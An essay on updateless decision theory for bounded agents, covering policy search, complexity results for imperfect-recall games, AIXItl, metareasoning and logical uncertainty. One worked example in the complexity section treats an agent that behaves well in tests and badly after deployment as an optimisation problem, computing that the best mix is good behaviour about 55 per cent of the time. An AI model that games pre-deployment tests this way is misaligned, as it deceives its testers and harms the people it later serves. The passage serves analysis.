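Suppose a prospector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of gold under a plot. Digging costs 30 dollars and any gold is worth 100. She can first pay 5 dollars for a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time. She starts by working out when she should dig. After a positive survey the chance of gold is one half, so digging is worth 50 − 30 = 20 dollars. After a negative survey the chance is about 6 per cent, so she should leave the plot alone. The survey comes out positive 32 per cent of the time, so buying it gains her 0.32 × 20 − 5 = 1.40 dollars on average.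 Digging without it would lose 10 dollars on average, so she should buy the survey and dig only if it is positive. Scoring that whole policy from the prior also gives 1.40 dollars.

Murphy (2000), in *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, describes the general version. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the environment has a hidden state that changes with the agent's actions, and the agent sees only imperfect signs of it. The agent summarises its history in a *belief state*, which is a probability for each hidden state. Without discounting, the value of a belief state *b* is

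*V*(*b*) = max over actions *a* of [*R*(*b*, *a*) + Σ_*y* *P*(*y* | *b*, *a*) × *V*(*b*′)]

Here *R* is the expected immediate reward, *y* is the next observation and *b*′ is the belief state after updating on it. In the ten-step problem with two actions and two observations, the agent might have to choose after any of 349,525 combinations of past actions and observations. Backward induction calculates two values for each combination, about 700,000 in all, instead of scoring 9 × 10^307 policies.

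Even this easy case can require a lot of computation, because the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Some exact methods work out the value of every possible belief state, not just those reachable from one prior. According to Murphy, the computation these methods need grows double-exponentially with the number of steps, and in 2000 they could handle only a few dozen hidden states.

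The shortcut works because of how the prior score breaks up. Consider one history *h*. The prior expected utility of a policy is

*P*(*h*) × (expected utility given *h*) + (contribution of all other branches).

Changing what the agent does at *h* normally affects only the expected utility given *h*, so *P*(*h*) cancels, as the factor of one half did with the shopkeeper's voucher.

A predictor can make backward induction fail in two ways. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the action at *h* changes *P*(*h*), because the agent reaches the city with probability 0.99 if it would pay and 0.01 if it would refuse. In counterfactual mugging, the probability of tails stays at one half, but the action after tails changes how much heads contributes to expected utility. Backward induction picks refusal in both cases, although paying has higher expected utility under the prior.

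The method also requires an agent that forgets nothing. To choose its last action, the agent has to know what it will believe at that point. If it will have forgotten its earlier choices by then, those beliefs depend on parts of the policy it has not yet chosen. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting *imperfect recall* and have studied the problems it causes in detail.

Imperfect recall also describes many predictors. Suppose the driver in the desert runs the hitchhiker's decision program once and offers the lift only if the program pays. The program receives the same input in the simulation as it later does in the city, and it cannot tell which run it is in. It is like a forgetful person who makes the same decision twice. If the policy is to pay with probability *p*, its prior expected utility is

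−1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*^2.

The square appears because the hitchhiker loses the 1,000 dollars only if the program pays both times. The best choice here is *p* = 1.

### Why there is no general shortcut

Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, gave a simple argument in 2024 that no method can avoid the search in every environment. For any policy, there is an environment where things go well for an agent with exactly that policy and terribly for every other agent, even one whose policy differs only in one entry for a situation that never arises. In that environment, scoring a nearly right policy gives the agent no hint about what to change. If the agent can learn about policies only by scoring them, it needs about a billion attempts on average in the five-step problem.

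An agent that can read a description of the environment might do much better. A predictor could implement Appel's environment by simulating the agent at each decision point in turn and paying only if every answer is the required one. Anyone with that predictor's program could copy the required answers from it. So the argument doesn't rule out a clever method that finds the best policy whenever it has the full description.

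Complexity theory gives strong reason to doubt that an agent can compute the best policy in practice. Imagine that Omega publishes a list of conditions, each listing acceptable answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as "yes to question 4, no to question 9, or yes to question 17". Omega picks a condition at random and puts its three questions to separate simulations of the agent, none of which knows about the others. It pays 100 dollars if at least one answer is acceptable. Scoring a policy is easy, because the agent only has to go through the list. But the best answer to question 4 depends on the answers to questions 9 and 17, and those questions also appear in other conditions with other questions.

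Deciding whether some policy satisfies every condition is a problem called 3SAT. It is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that there is no fast method for 3SAT.

Koller and Megiddo published the first hardness results of this kind in 1992, for games in which two players have opposed interests. They showed that it is NP-hard to determine whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff against every opponent, and harder still if the opponent also has imperfect recall. For games in which both players have perfect recall, they found an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of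 play.

These results apply when an opponent with opposed interests knows the agent's policy. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, describe the *Stackelberg strategy*, the best one for a player to commit to when the opponent will respond in its own interest. When interests are opposed, this is also the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. An agent with perfect recall can therefore plan efficiently against an enemy who knows its policy, if it has the whole game tree. Planning becomes difficult when the agent must also coordinate choices that cannot use one another's information.

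The problem is hard even without an opponent. In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen proved that for a single player with imperfect recall and no chance events, it is NP-hard to decide whether some randomised policy reaches a given expected payoff. Their proof uses a version of the 3SAT puzzle in which the player's own random choices select the condition. The best deterministic policy, however, is easy to find. Without chance events, each deterministic policy leads to a single outcome, so the player can check, for each outcome, whether a consistent set of choices leads there.

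They also give a game in which the player chooses left or right three times without knowing which turn it is. The player loses 2 points for three lefts, 1 point for three rights, and nothing otherwise. The best probability of going left is √2 − 1, which is irrational, so no list of fractions can give the best policy exactly. This is why these theorems usually concern whether some policy is worth at least a given amount.

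Chance events make the best deterministic policy hard to find as well. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that finding the best single-player policy is NP-hard even when the game tree is very shallow. Their proof covers games only four moves deep, with two actions at each decision point, in which the player never reaches the same decision point twice in one game. At least one of the best policies in such a game is deterministic, so ruling out randomisation does not make the problem easier. The problem is also NP-hard in games three moves deep with a single decision point that the player can reach repeatedly.

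Settling for a nearly best policy does not avoid the problem either. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy reaches a target or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin, for any margin below one eighth of the range of payoffs. The 3SAT puzzle shows where the eighth comes from. An agent that answers every question by tossing a coin fails a condition only if all three answers are wrong, which happens one time in eight, so it earns 87.50 dollars on average. It is hard to tell whether any policy can earn much more. According to the same paper, *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert and colleagues, 2020) showed that the exact problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which may be harder than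 anything in NP.

All these results measure running time against the size of the full game tree. Dai's agent has a world program instead, which can be very short even if its tree is enormous, just as the rules of a card game fit on a page. Li and colleagues cite a result for one such compact format, in which several cooperating agents each see different facts. Deciding whether they can succeed is among the hardest problems in the class NEXP. No algorithm can solve those problems in polynomial time, and the proof does not assume that P ≠ NP.

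Hardness proofs concern the worst case, and typical problems might be easier. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 problems using Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer (up to a small tolerance) if it finishes. The time limit was four hours for most problems, and Gurobi finished only 28 per cent of the 61. It failed on trees of more than about 100,000 nodes for one type of problem and about 20,000 for the others. A seven-step problem with two actions and two observations at each step already exceeds the lower limit, with a tree of 32,767 nodes.

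Methods that only look for improvements near the current policy handled trees with many millions of nodes. In the detailed results, they found the best policy in every case where Gurobi finished and determined its value. But the paper includes a constructed example in which all of these methods stop at a policy that can be arbitrarily worse than the best.

One of its simpler examples shows how a nearby search can go wrong. A tester runs an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell testing from deployment. Once deployed, it gets 1 point for behaving well and 10 for behaving badly, but if it behaves badly in a test it gets nothing. Suppose the tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. If the agent behaves well with probability *p*, its expected score is

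(10 − 9*p*) × (0.2 + 0.16*p* + 0.64*p*^2).

Always behaving badly scores 2 and always behaving well scores 1. The best policy is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which scores about 2.43. But an agent that starts at *p* = 0, always behaving badly, scores slightly less if it behaves well 1 per cent of the time. If it accepts only small changes that raise its score, it never leaves *p* = 0.

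### Calculations are observations too

The agent also has to score each policy it examines. This means working out how a lender, a rival or a copy of itself would respond to the policy, which may take a long calculation. The result then influences what the agent does, just as an observation would.

For this reason, Appel distinguishes two kinds of information. A *plannable observation* is an input for which the policy has an entry, such as "Omega says the coin landed tails". An *unplanned observation* affects the agent's choice even though the policy has no entry for it. One example is the agent's estimate of how much its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. A different estimate might have led the agent to choose a different policy, but the policy has no entry such as "if the estimate is 3 per cent, do this".

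Calculation can undo the benefit of deciding in advance, just as updating on a coin toss can. Suppose that Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for 10 dollars if the digit is odd. An agent may calculate the digit while scoring its policies. If the digit turns out to be odd and the agent then gives the even case a probability of zero, it will refuse to pay, even though it has observed nothing outside itself.

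One response is to add entries to the policy for the results of calculations, so that the agent can plan for them. Suppose that before each action in the three-step problem, the agent does a calculation with two possible results. It then needs two entries for its first action, eight for its second and 32 for its third. This makes 42 entries instead of 7, and about 4.4 trillion possible policies instead of 128.

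The larger table also requires new calculations. To fill in the entry for "my calculation suggests that paying is worthwhile", the agent has to estimate how its action in that case would affect the case where the calculation suggests the opposite. The table has no entry for the result of that estimate. The agent could add one, but filling it in would take further calculation, and so on without end. Putting all the answers into the prior doesn't help, because consulting such a prior would take a great deal of computation, and the agent would again have no planned response to what it found there.

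Nor should the agent refuse to calculate. Suppose someone offers it 10 dollars for saying whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even, and it can work out the digit in a second. Any answer it fixes beforehand is worth 5 dollars on average, whereas calculating first is worth 10. In general, if *x* is an unknown fact, *y* is an action and *f*(*x*, *y*) is the resulting utility, then

max over *y* of E[*f*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ E[max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)].

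On the left the agent picks one action for all values of *x*, and on the right it learns *x* before acting. A policy that specifies an action for each value of *x* does as well as the right-hand side, and it can do better if the policy itself affects how likely each *x* is, as the hitchhiker's does. But to pick a good policy, the agent has to know *f* and how the policy affects *x*, which usually takes more calculation. Any workable method therefore has to let in some information the agent has not planned for. This includes designs that run a logical inductor (an algorithm that keeps improving its probabilities for mathematical statements) for a while before fixing the policy.

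### What the prior hides

An agent with unlimited computing power could search for the best policy, but it would still need a prior that covers how the environment would respond to each policy. UDT1.1 assumes the agent already has this knowledge. According to Appel, this assumption is why a decade of work on turning the theory into an algorithm made little progress.

The diagnosis comes from *learning theory*, which asks whether an agent can learn to behave well in every environment in a given set. The answer depends on the set. Suppose an agent has to learn which strings of 20 binary digits have some property. If the property could be anything, the agent can infer nothing about the remaining strings from those it has checked, so it would have to check all 1,048,576. If it knows that the property depends on only one digit, there are 40 possible rules, and six well-chosen examples are enough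 to identify the right one.

The set of all environments that can read a policy is far richer than the set of all properties of strings, and for every policy it includes an environment in which only that policy does well. If an agent's prior gave all these environments the same weight, every policy would be equally good by that prior, and even a perfect search could not find a better one. A prior can favour some policies only by favouring some environments, so a designer who wants the agent to do well has to say which environments to favour and why.

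One objection is that an agent which learns about its environment is updating after all. Appel replies that this objection has force only while the contents of the prior are left unspecified. If the agent does not learn how predictors behave, its designer has to put that knowledge in from the start. This seems right about the rules of the game, because an agent can learn how accurate Omega is and still give heads its full weight when it decides whether to pay. But the line between learning the rules and learning the outcome is not always clear, particularly when both come out of the same calculation, and Appel's reply gives no way to draw it.

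Assumptions about the environment can make the search much smaller. Suppose the agent knows that the predictors in a ten-step problem respond to only three particular entries of its policy. It can try all eight ways of filling in those three and use backward induction for the rest, since no predictor responds to them. This takes about 5.6 million action-value calculations, instead of scoring 9 × 10^307 policies. Each additional entry that a predictor responds to doubles the work, so the method is practical for a dozen such entries but not for a hundred.

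Restricting the policies is less useful here than restricting the environment. An agent can estimate the values of policies by simulating trees of possible futures. Murphy reports that the number of trees needed to score every policy in a class depends on the class's *VC dimension*, not on how complicated the environment is. With two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of decision points at which the class allows every combination of actions. It is 1,023 for the full set of ten-step policies, but only 1 for policies that switch from one action to the other when some measurement passes a threshold. The smaller class therefore needs fewer trees, but this relies on using the same trees for every policy. If a predictor reads the policy, the possible futures change with the policy, and the agent has to simulate them again.

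Appel assumed that small changes to the policy have nearly linear effects, and then looked for a good local optimum. He thought this was reasonable because methods with no general guarantee often work well in practice, as in the training of neural networks. How well this approach works with predictors depends partly on what an agent can find out about them. An agent that deals with the same lender many times can learn which habits get it loans. But an agent that meets Omega once, after the coin has landed tails, never sees what would have happened on heads, so it has to use what it knows about other predictors to judge whether it is dealing with Omega or No-mega.

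## Keeping the best policy found so far and improving it

A bounded agent cannot list every policy, and it usually has no quick way to find the best one. It can still hold one complete policy at all times, act on it when it has to, and use spare time to look for a better one. The policy it holds is its *best policy so far*, the one with the highest estimated prior expected utility among those it has examined. The phrase describes what the agent stores and is not the name of an established theory.

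### The search loop

The procedure can run as a loop:

1. Start with a default policy that covers every history, such as "refuse all strange offers".
2. Pick a candidate policy and spend some computation estimating its prior expected utility.
3. Estimate the current policy's prior expected utility again, with the same amount of computation.
4. If the candidate's score is higher by more than a chosen margin, make it the current policy.
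5. Go back to step 2. Whenever the agent has to act, look up what the current policy prescribes for the present history and do that.

The default policy can be a short rule with a list of exceptions, which covers every history without a separate table entry for each. Each improvement can add an exception, such as "but pay Omega".

This is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it can return its current answer whenever it is stopped and tends to return better answers the longer it runs. *Agent Design Space*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, notes that such an algorithm can keep its answers from getting worse by storing the best solution found so far. The score comes from UDT1.1. The default and the contest between candidates closely resemble parts of a 2011 algorithm by Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber, described below. The margin and the fresh estimate in step 3 are additions,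 as is the combination of all five steps, so no published theorem covers the whole loop.

Step 2 leaves open which candidates to try and for how long. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes one answer, Levin search. The searcher gives every program a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. In a round with time limit *T*, each program gets its weight times *T*, and *T* doubles after every round. A program with a weight of one thousandth that needs one second of testing gets it within about 4,000 seconds, however many other programs there are.

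Levin search stops when it finds a solution that it can check. A policy search has no such stopping point, because a policy's score does not show whether a better policy exists. Schmidhuber handles a similar problem by running two searches with equal resources. One tries programs from scratch, and the other tries only programs that begin with the best one found so far. If the best program so far can already solve every future task, the system can never confirm this, but it wastes at most half of its later running time on alternatives.

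### Exact and noisy scores

Suppose the agent can calculate scores exactly and there are finitely many policies. Every replacement then raises the score, so the loop never returns to a policy it has dropped. If all policies are worth between 0 and 100 dollars and the margin is 1 dollar, the loop makes fewer than 100 replacements. If it also examines every policy eventually, it ends with one that is within a dollar of the best. (If it examines only small changes to the current policy, it may stop at a local optimum.)

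In practice the agent has to estimate scores, for example by simulating a game many times and averaging the results. In Omega's game, a payer gets either 100 dollars or −10, so the results have a standard deviation of 55 dollars, and the average of 100 simulated games is typically off by about 5.50 dollars. If the agent uses 100 games each to compare 100 policies that are all worth nothing but whose results vary just as much, the one that looks best will, on average, appear to be worth nearly 14 dollars.

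This happens because the search favours policies whose estimates are too high by chance. The agent may adopt a worthless policy, and that policy's inflated score may then keep out a better one. The margin deals with the first problem if it is large enough for the noise, and the fresh estimate in step 3 deals with the second. If every estimate is within half the margin of the true value, every replacement is a real improvement. With 100 estimates and a margin of 10 dollars, about 1,500 simulated games per estimate give a 95 per cent chance that all the estimates are this accurate, if the errors follow a bell curve. A cruder bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the errors requires 242,000 games per estimate.

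If the loop runs indefinitely with a fixed number of simulated games per candidate, the agent will eventually overestimate a bad policy by enough to clear the margin. The estimates therefore have to become more precise as the number of candidates grows.

### Accepting only proven claims

Another way to avoid overrated policies is to accept a score only if it comes with a proof. Marcus Hutter used this idea in AIXItl, which he described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The *t* and *l* stand for limits on the time and length of the programs AIXItl considers.

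In every cycle, each of these programs proposes an action and claims a certain amount of future reward. Hutter calls a program a *valid approximation* if its claim never exceeds the reward it can really expect, whatever the history. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. It goes through all strings of a certain length, looking for proofs that some program is a valid approximation, and keeps the programs with such proofs.
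2. It discards programs longer than *l*.
3. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs. It stops any that take longer than *t* and counts their claims as zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

Every claim is a lower bound, so the program with the highest claim is worth at least that much, whereas the program with the highest noisy estimate may be worth less than its estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl always claims at least as much as any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof. Programs with provable claims can also come arbitrarily close to the best achievable value by running a slow calculation that approaches it from below, stopping after a fixed number of steps, and claiming the value reached.

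Each cycle of AIXItl takes time proportional to 2^*l* × *t*, and 2^*l* is about 1.3 × 10^30 for programs of only 100 bits. Checking the proofs beforehand usually takes far longer, because the proofs are longer than the programs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that AIXItl may pass over a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions in time.

The same caution could cost an agent the 45 dollars in Omega's game. Paying is worth 50 × (*a* − *b*) − 5 dollars more than refusing, where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that Omega rewards a payer and a refuser. An agent that can prove only that *a* − *b* is at least 0.3 can claim 10 dollars for paying, which beats the 0 for refusing. But if it can prove only that the difference is at least 0.05, its claim for paying is −2.50 dollars and it keeps refusing, even if Omega is perfect.

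AIXItl would refuse in any case once it had seen tails. It selects a program anew in every cycle, averaging reward over only the environments consistent with the history so far. Hutter leaves these averages unnormalised, since rescaling them would not change the ranking. The agent loses its advantage because the heads branch is excluded. An updateless agent could use the same proof requirement, but the proofs would have to concern prior expected utility.

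Hutter mentions another difficulty, which affects any agent that changes policies partway through. A program must be able to continue what another has begun, which can be as hard as taking over someone else's game of chess. Suppose an agent's current policy is to buy a 20-dollar train ticket on Monday and travel on Tuesday. On Monday night, after buying the ticket, it discovers the policy of buying no ticket and taking a 12-dollar bus. Scored from the start, the bus policy costs 8 dollars less, but switching now would bring the total cost to 32 dollars. The agent should instead score the policy "follow the old policy until Monday night and the new one afterwards". It can still score this policy from the prior, counting every branch.

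### Searching by trial

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (2011), dispensed with proofs and relied on repeated trials. Their algorithm goes through a list of all programs, each of which reads the history and may alter a default probability for each action. It works in stages called epochs. In epoch *n*, it does the following:

- It considers the first *N* programs on the list and gives each of them *C* computing steps per action.
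- It runs each program for *E* episodes (complete runs of the task) and averages the results.
- It uses the program with the highest average for *X* further episodes.

All four numbers grow without limit from one epoch to the next. The limit on computing steps means that a program that never halts cannot hold up the search. *E* has to grow faster than *N*, so that the estimates become reliable faster than candidates accumulate. If *σ*² is an upper bound on the variance of the results, the probability that any estimate is off by at least *ε*/4 is at most

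(*N*/*E*) × (16*σ*²/*ε*²),

which shrinks towards zero. *X* has to grow faster than *N* × *E*, so that the agent spends a shrinking share of its time on trials. Under these conditions, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber proved that the average result converges in probability to the best that any program can achieve.

They tested the algorithm on a grid of 49 states in which the agent saw only a 0 or a 1 at each step, and its moves went the wrong way 30 per cent of the time. The best policy depended only on the last three observations. It was number 128 on their list, and since each epoch added ten policies, it entered the search in epoch 13. In the first epochs, the winning policies scored far more in the trials than they earned afterwards. Performance became stable after about epoch 20. They restricted the list of policies to make this search feasible, and they do not claim that the general algorithm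 is practical.

The method suits updateless choice because it averages over whole episodes. If each episode of Omega's game begins with a new coin toss, a policy's average includes heads and tails in the right proportions, and the algorithm never drops a branch because of an observation made during an episode. An agent that meets Omega only once has no real episodes to average, but it can simulate them by drawing games from its prior.

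The theorem covers partially observable environments with finitely many states, actions and observations, in which every episode ends and the average length has an upper bound. Such an environment responds only to the agent's actions and does not read its policy. However, the proof seems to need only that each policy's results have a fixed average and bounded variance, so it should extend to a predictor that reads the policy running in that episode. It would not extend to a predictor that reads the whole search program or changes its behaviour between episodes.

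Algorithms that learn the value of individual actions have more trouble with predictors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues showed that such an algorithm can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose actions are all best given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable, because once the predictor expects the agent to take one box, taking both would earn slightly more. A search that compares the average results of whole policies can settle on always taking one box.

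Past results are a poor guide when the task changes. In an example from Schmidhuber, an agent chooses between two boxes on each trial. On trial *n*, the left box contains 100 × *n* Swiss francs and the right box 2^*n*. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials, so a search over those trials keeps the policy "open the left box". On the tenth trial, the left box holds 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024. To switch in time, the agent has to score policies with a model that predicts the later trials.

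### When to stop thinking

When asked to act, an agent may be able to continue the loop for a while before it responds. If Omega is willing to wait an hour, for example, the agent has to decide whether to use the hour. *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* criticizes updateless decision theory for neglecting this question. Its opening post suggests that a bounded agent might converge on the theory's answer over time, or might do better by updating on what it observes.

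The usual approach is to compare the expected improvement with the cost of delay. Further computation is worthwhile if

E[score of the policy held afterwards] − score of the current policy > cost of the time.

Suppose an hour of searching costs 1.50 dollars and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a policy worth 10 dollars more. The expected gain is 2 dollars, so the agent should search. If it finds nothing and the chance for the next hour drops to 10 per cent, the expected gain is 1 dollar, so it should stop.

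Looking only one hour ahead can make the agent stop too early. A two-hour calculation that costs 1.50 dollars per hour might have an even chance of gaining 10 dollars but give no result after the first hour. The first hour by itself is then a loss of 1.50 dollars, although the whole calculation is worth 5 − 3 = 2 dollars. The agent could compare longer plans for its computation, but this also takes time.

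*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) discusses this regress. A *metalevel rational* agent always chooses the best computation to perform, but that choice is often harder than the original decision. Rough versions of metalevel rationality, such as limiting how far a chess program looks ahead, work in practice. The economist Herbert Simon's *satisficing* agents avoid the calculation by searching until they find an option that meets a preset standard.

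An agent must also find the right answer in time to use it. Russell and Subramanian call the ability to find it eventually *calculative rationality*, and their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. An exhaustive search for the best policy under UDT1.1 would also finish too late.

They propose judging the whole program instead. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment:

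*l*\* = argmax over *l* in *L*_*M* of *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *L*_*M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V* is the value of running program *l* on that machine in environment *E*. The time a program spends computing already affects its value, so computation needs no separate penalty. A stopping rule is part of the program. Russell and Subramanian constructed provably optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrated them with an automated mail-sorting facility.

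Like updateless choice, bounded optimality replaces a series of separate decisions with one choice made beforehand. If a designer averages over both ways Omega's coin can land, and includes Omega's response to the program in *V*, a program that pays after tails will outscore an otherwise identical one that refuses. The definition gives the loop a standard to aim at, but it provides no method for finding the best program, so the search is as hard as before for a bounded designer.

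The prior score also shows why an agent can put off much of its thinking. Suppose a history has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and spending 1 dollar on an hour's thought would improve the policy's entry for it by 50 dollars. Thinking in advance costs 1 dollar for certain and gains 5 cents on average. If the agent thinks only when the history arises, it gains a net 49 dollars in that case, or 4.9 cents on average. The agent therefore does better to wait, unless someone will respond to the entry before the history arises.

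### What may change the score

Suppose the agent's default is to refuse, and it does not think about Omega until the coin has landed tails and Omega asks for 10 dollars. The agent has a minute to reply, and Omega's prediction accounted for the thinking it would do in that minute. The agent now uses the loop to examine the policy of paying.

| Score used after tails | Refuse | Pay | Policy after the comparison |
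|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expected utility | 0 | 45 | Pay |
| Expected utility after updating on tails | 0 | −10 | Refuse |

Only the prior score lets the agent improve its policy here. So new calculation may change a policy's score, but observations may not.

A formula makes the rule more exact. After *t* steps of computation, the score of a policy *π* is

*S*_*t*(*π*) = Σ_*w* *P*(*w*) × *Û*_*t*(*w*, *π*).

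*P*(*w*) is the prior probability of world *w*, and *Û*_*t*(*w*, *π*) is the agent's current estimate of how well policy *π* would do in that world. The agent improves these estimates by calculating, but keeps *P*(*w*) fixed whatever it observes.

The agent can still use its observations to decide which worlds in its prior to consider. After hearing Omega's explanation, it can use its minute to consider only the worlds whose outcomes depend on what it does when it hears that explanation. But it has to include the worlds where the coin landed heads, and any where it will meet No-mega, who rewards people for refusing.

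Estimating *Û*_*t* for a candidate also raises the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if an agent conditions on its algorithm outputting *π* when it does not, the agent is conditioning on an event of probability zero. A bounded agent may avoid this problem while it is still uncertain what it will choose, but not once it can foresee its choice.

A commenter on Martín Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed nearly the same rule, that agents should be "update-on-computations but updateless-on-observations". The commenter argued that such an agent never has an incentive to avoid thinking clearly and can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like situations that are common in the real world.

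Soto replied, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, that there is no sharp line between information from observation and information from calculation. The commenter thought a designer could draw one by specifying a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive. Anything that came through the channel would then count as an observation, and anything the agent worked out internally would count as a calculation. Another participant added that a mathematical question only ever had one possible answer, whereas an observation rules out possibilities that were consistent, so even an agent with unlimited computing power would still need it.

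A designer can build an agent on the channel definition, but the agent will then treat the same fact differently depending on how it learned it. Reading a digit of pi in a reference book counts as an observation, which the agent may not use to change its weights, but if it works out the digit itself, it may revise its estimates. Whether a result from a separate computer counts as an observation depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the agent. This matters most when somebody has bet money on the digit.

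### When calculation reveals the coin

The rule breaks down when Omega uses a digit of pi in place of the coin, a variant that Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. As before, an odd digit counts as tails, and the digit is in fact odd. An agent that follows the rule exactly goes through these stages:

| Stage of the search | Probability of an odd digit | Score for refusing | Score for paying | Current policy |
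|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1/2 | 0 | Not yet examined | Refuse |
| After a rough estimate | 1/2 | 0 | 45 | Pay |
| After calculating the digit | 1 | 0 | −10 | Refuse |

The agent finds the right policy, then abandons it after more thinking. With a real coin, heads and tails are separate worlds with fixed weights, so thinking can't remove either one. But the digit that takes the coin's place here is the same in every world, and the agent's uncertainty about it is part of the estimates *Û*_*t*, which the rule allows the agent to revise. The calculation that makes the score more accurate also reveals the digit.

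Paying never had any chance of earning money, but *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a version, due to Dai, that makes it hard to accept that refusing was therefore right. The agent has to choose a decision algorithm before it can calculate the digit, although it will be able to do so by the time it receives the offer. When it chooses, it gives each outcome a probability of one half, so it would want to write an algorithm that pays even when faced with a proof that the digit came out the wrong way.

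*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* contrasts a "stupid" agent, which cannot calculate the outcome and should pay, with a "smart" one. A bounded agent is "stupid" early in its search and "smart" later.

A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the puzzle is not well defined if the agent checks the digit for itself. If the digit is even, an agent that checks will find that it is even, so there is no fact about what it would have done after verifying that it was odd. One answer is that Omega can run the agent's program on an input reporting an odd digit, because a policy specifies an action for every input, including false ones. This works if the agent takes the digit from Omega's message, but if the agent relies on its own calculation, Omega must also tamper with that calculation in the simulation.

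The commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepted that an agent following the rule would lose money in such cases, but saw no reason to think they would be common. The commenter also suggested that the agent might protect itself in these cases by other means, such as building a second agent that would pay. Soto answered that bargaining could create equivalent situations even if nobody ever stakes money on pi. He added that the agent would have to choose its precommitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose a bad one.

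For a digit of pi, the loop could keep the early probability of one half and use it in every later score. But the agent would have to know which results to treat this way. If it also froze its estimate of Omega's accuracy, it could never correct a mistake about whether paying is worthwhile. The agent needs a way to choose the policy before it finishes the damaging calculation, while still letting useful calculations affect what it does later.

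### Copies with different computing time

The loop can also harm an agent that exists in several places. In the coin game with prizes of 10 and 20 dollars, the agent gets nothing unless its choice matches the one its simulated copy makes for the other side of the coin. Suppose the default policy is to take 10 dollars on both sides. The real agent has an hour to think and discovers that taking 20 on both sides is better. Its copy has only a second to think, so it keeps the default. Their choices differ and the agent gets nothing, whereas it would have received 10 dollars if both had kept the default.

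Both were acting on the best policy they had found, and the score of that policy never fell. But the score assumed that every copy would follow the same policy. If each copy independently finds the better policy with probability *r* and acts on it, the expected payoff is

20 × *r*² + 10 × (1 − *r*)².

This is 10 dollars when *r* is zero, falls to about 6.67 dollars when *r* is one third, and returns to 10 only when *r* reaches two thirds, so a little extra thinking is worse than none.

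It doesn't help for the faster copy to consider only its own choice, because it would then take 20 whenever *r* is above one third, as a UDT1.0 agent would. When *r* is between one third and two thirds, each copy that switches is responding correctly to the other's likely behaviour, but the agent would do better on average with a policy of never switching.

Appel's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes a more general form of this problem. Versions of an agent that have made different unplanned observations, such as the results of different calculations, can disagree about what their actions bring about and therefore act in conflicting ways. Giving one version more computing time does not fix this, because the others may still disagree with it.

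One remedy is to let the policy depend on the stage of the search. The agent then compares rules such as "take 20 if you have found the better policy, otherwise take 10" and "take 10 at every stage", and picks the first only if *r* is above two thirds. Another is to have all copies act on the policy the loop held after a fixed number of steps that even the slowest can complete. They will then act on the same policy if the search is deterministic and starts from the same information. The drawback is that in this game the faster copy has to ignore what it discovered later, though it can still use the extra time for decisions that do not have to match anyone else's.

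### A predictor that reads an early policy

A predictor may also respond to the agent's policy before the search improves it. Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can read the agent's current policy but does not work out how it will change. The agent's default is to refuse to pay for past favours, and it would need another hour to find the policy of paying. The driver has to decide now, so she will almost certainly leave without the agent.

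With the fare and accuracy used earlier, holding the wrong policy at that moment costs the agent 979,010 dollars on average, and no later improvement can recover that money. If the driver misjudges the agent and rescues it anyway, switching to paying on the way to the city only loses the agent another 1,000 dollars. Judged from the prior, refusing at first and then paying in the city is worth 10 dollars less than refusing throughout.

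The result is different if the driver predicts what the agent will do in the city, including any change of mind on the way. An agent that will discover the policy of paying then gets the same offer as one that already has it. So to score a change of policy, the agent has to know which stage of its search each predictor responds to.

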